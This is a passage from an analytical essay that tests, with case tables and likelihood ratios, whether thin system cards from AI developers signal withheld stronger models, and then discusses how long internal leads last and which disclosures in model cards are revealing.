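The same reader would probably have been right to suspect a withheld model at other times too. OpenAI published a card for GPT-4.5 on time in February 2025, while o3 was still unreleased. Haste could also explain all three gaps in documentation, since a company racing its competitors starts work on its next model early and is often late to finish documenting the current one. No developer has yet pulled far enough ahead to escape competition, so the central prediction remains untested. Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in capability for Anthropic, but the company published a longer card for it.

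### Counting the cases

By a strict standard, almost every launch document is thin and almost every developer is withholding something, so a count needs rules. Here, a model's documentation is thin if, when the model was launched or announced, the developer had published none or had left out results on the dangerous abilities of most concern. Missing details about model size or training do not make it thin, because by that standard even the long card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would qualify.

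A withheld model with no known document of its own takes its code from the developer's latest card for a flagship model, which is what readers had at the time. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber therefore take their code from the long GPT-6 Astra card, and the model behind the mathematical result takes its code from the GPT-5.5 card. Gemini 4 Carbon takes its code from the Argon card and counts as thin, assuming Google kept to its usual brief format.

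A developer counts as withholding if public evidence points to a specific model or ability that was clearly stronger than what the developer offered everyone. General release must also have been at least 30 days away or had no known date. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview was too short to qualify. Deep research qualifies because, when it launched, OpenAI had already announced o3 but did not release it for another 73 days. The table covers the withheld and restricted models above and the six launches from 2023 to 2025 that critics discuss most.

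| | Stronger capability withheld | None known |
|---|---|---|
| Thin document | Deep research, Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 |
| Fuller document | GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the unit distance model, GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-4, GPT-5.6 |

On these figures, a thin document is evidence against withholding. Documents were thin in 2 of the 8 cases with a withheld capability (25%) and in 4 of the 6 without one (67%), a likelihood ratio of about 0.38. Seeing a thin document would therefore lower an initial 50% estimate of the chance of withholding to 27%.

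Several of the codes are disputable, so the next table shows how the results change under different codes. The first two changes start from the main count. The last three build on one another and favor the suspicion that thinner system cards signal withheld capabilities.

| Change | Thin when withheld | Thin when not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 0.38 |
| Deep research counts as not withheld, since OpenAI had announced o3 | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.20 |
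| GPT-5.6 counts as withheld despite the short preview | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 0.28 |
| The three OpenAI models judged by another model's card count as thin | 5 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 also counts as withheld | 6 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 1.11 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 also join the count | 8 of 12 | 3 of 6 | 1.33 |

Counting a model without its own document as having a thin one changes the result most, raising the ratio from 0.38 to 0.94. But it makes the test partly circular, because a company that withholds a model completely will seldom write a launch document for it. Llama 4 was recoded because Meta had previewed a larger version, Behemoth, that was still in training. Even with every change that supports the suspicion, a thin document would raise a 50% estimate only to 57%, a weaker effect than the ratio of nearly 2 in the theoretical example built to favor the suspicious reader.

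Chance could easily have produced the main result. If thin documents were unrelated to withholding, 14 cases would show an association at least this strong in the same direction about 16% of the time. That figure assumes the cases are independent, but 8 of them are from OpenAI and several involve the same family of models.

The ratio of 0.38 is probably also lower than it would be for a complete list of launches, because of how the cases were selected. Most of the withheld models are known because the developer announced them, and a developer that announces a model usually documents it. The launches without a known hidden model come mainly from news stories about missing reports, so they are less documented than a typical launch. The size of this effect can't be calculated from these cases.

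Successfully concealed models would distort the table further, because they cannot be counted. If Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI was hiding a much stronger model when it published one of the four thin documents in the right-hand column, that launch belongs in the left-hand column. Moving two of the four would raise the ratio from 0.38 to 0.80, and moving three would raise it to 1.36. So the suspicion could be correct if most of those launches concealed a much stronger model that has never been revealed. Keeping that many secrets through staff changes and later releases would be difficult, but the table alone cannot rule it out.

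### The size of the lead

Leading developers nearly always have a stronger model in-house than the one they sell, because they train the next model while selling the current one and test it before release. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public 25 days after GPT-6 Astra launched, so OpenAI must have been working on the successor around the time it published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra.

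If developers have a stronger internal model 95% of the time, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a reader's estimate only from 95% to about 97%. A more useful question is how many months ahead the internal model is, and whether that lead is growing.

The known gaps are hard to compare because they start and end at different points.

| Model | Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
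| GPT-2, full version | Announcement, February 2019 | Public release, November 2019 | 264 days |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date of Q*, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 2026 | Published results, April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | 105 days |
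| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, June 2026 | Broad release, July 2026 | 13 days |

The ten months for o1 may be too long. Buck and Anders count from November 2023 because a project called Q* existed by then, but that doesn't show that the model was finished. The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are too short as a measure of OpenAI's lead, since its staff must have had the model before the partners did. The 105 days for Mythos understate the delay in releasing its hacking capabilities, which Fable 5 did not offer.

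Subject to those reservations, the longest secret leads in the table are from 2022 to 2024, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a card and GPT-4o with a late one. The leads from 2026 are shorter, and the cards are longer. This pattern is some evidence that thinner cards signal withheld capabilities. But competition and regulation both increased over the same years, and either could have shortened the leads or lengthened the cards.

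Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much of an advantage insiders currently have. Buck, a well-connected safety researcher, guessed that a job with access to a frontier company's secrets would be as useful to him as learning what he would otherwise find out about 2.5 months sooner. The median answer from employees he asked was similar.

Buck's figure of 2.5 months values everything an employee learns, so it doesn't measure how far ahead internal models are. He considered knowledge of safety training and of how the companies deal with risk more important than early knowledge of capabilities. Staff can also misjudge what they have, as the people who worked on ChatGPT did when its success surprised them. Buck is not very sure of the figure and warns that it could grow. Two months would also matter more if AI research sped up, because more would happen in that time.

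### More direct signs of a stronger model

Some statements in launch documents are better evidence about unreleased models than the documents' length. The most useful is the date staff began using the model. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview, so readers could work out the 42-day gap. OpenAI did not give it for GPT-6 Astra, but did disclose that the model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and that a period of restricted use came before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. Readers therefore know there was an internal period, but not how long it lasted.

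OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card again has a separate section on internal use, which Mowshowitz summed up in two sentences. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, includes four examples of staff using the model and a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Those few pages are more relevant than hundreds on other subjects to a reader worried about a company using its best models to pull ahead.

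The exact wording of a claim can also hint at whether a company has a stronger model it hasn't released. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained", which leaves room only for a stronger model still in training. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which would be true however strong its unreleased models were. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as "the first model we are deploying externally" to reach its high level for AI self-improvement, so GPT-6.1 Astra or another internal model could have reached that level earlier. Such phrases are weak evidence by themselves because lawyers may routinely insist on them, but a change from "trained" to "deployed" in one company's cards would be worth noticing.

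Results from unnamed models are stronger evidence, because they prove that a particular ability exists. The unit distance result showed that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could do original mathematics. Such results still give a limited picture. An internal OpenAI model also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but a model that excels at competition problems may be too slow, expensive or awkward for ordinary work. Companies also choose which results to announce, and are more likely to announce a proof than a new way to break into computers.

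Access lists and their terms can show which abilities a developer considers too risky for the public. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defensive security work, which pointed to concern about hacking. But a developer may also restrict access because it lacks computing power. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. For models that never leave the company, access lists are no help, and outsiders depend on dates of internal use, announced results and leaks.
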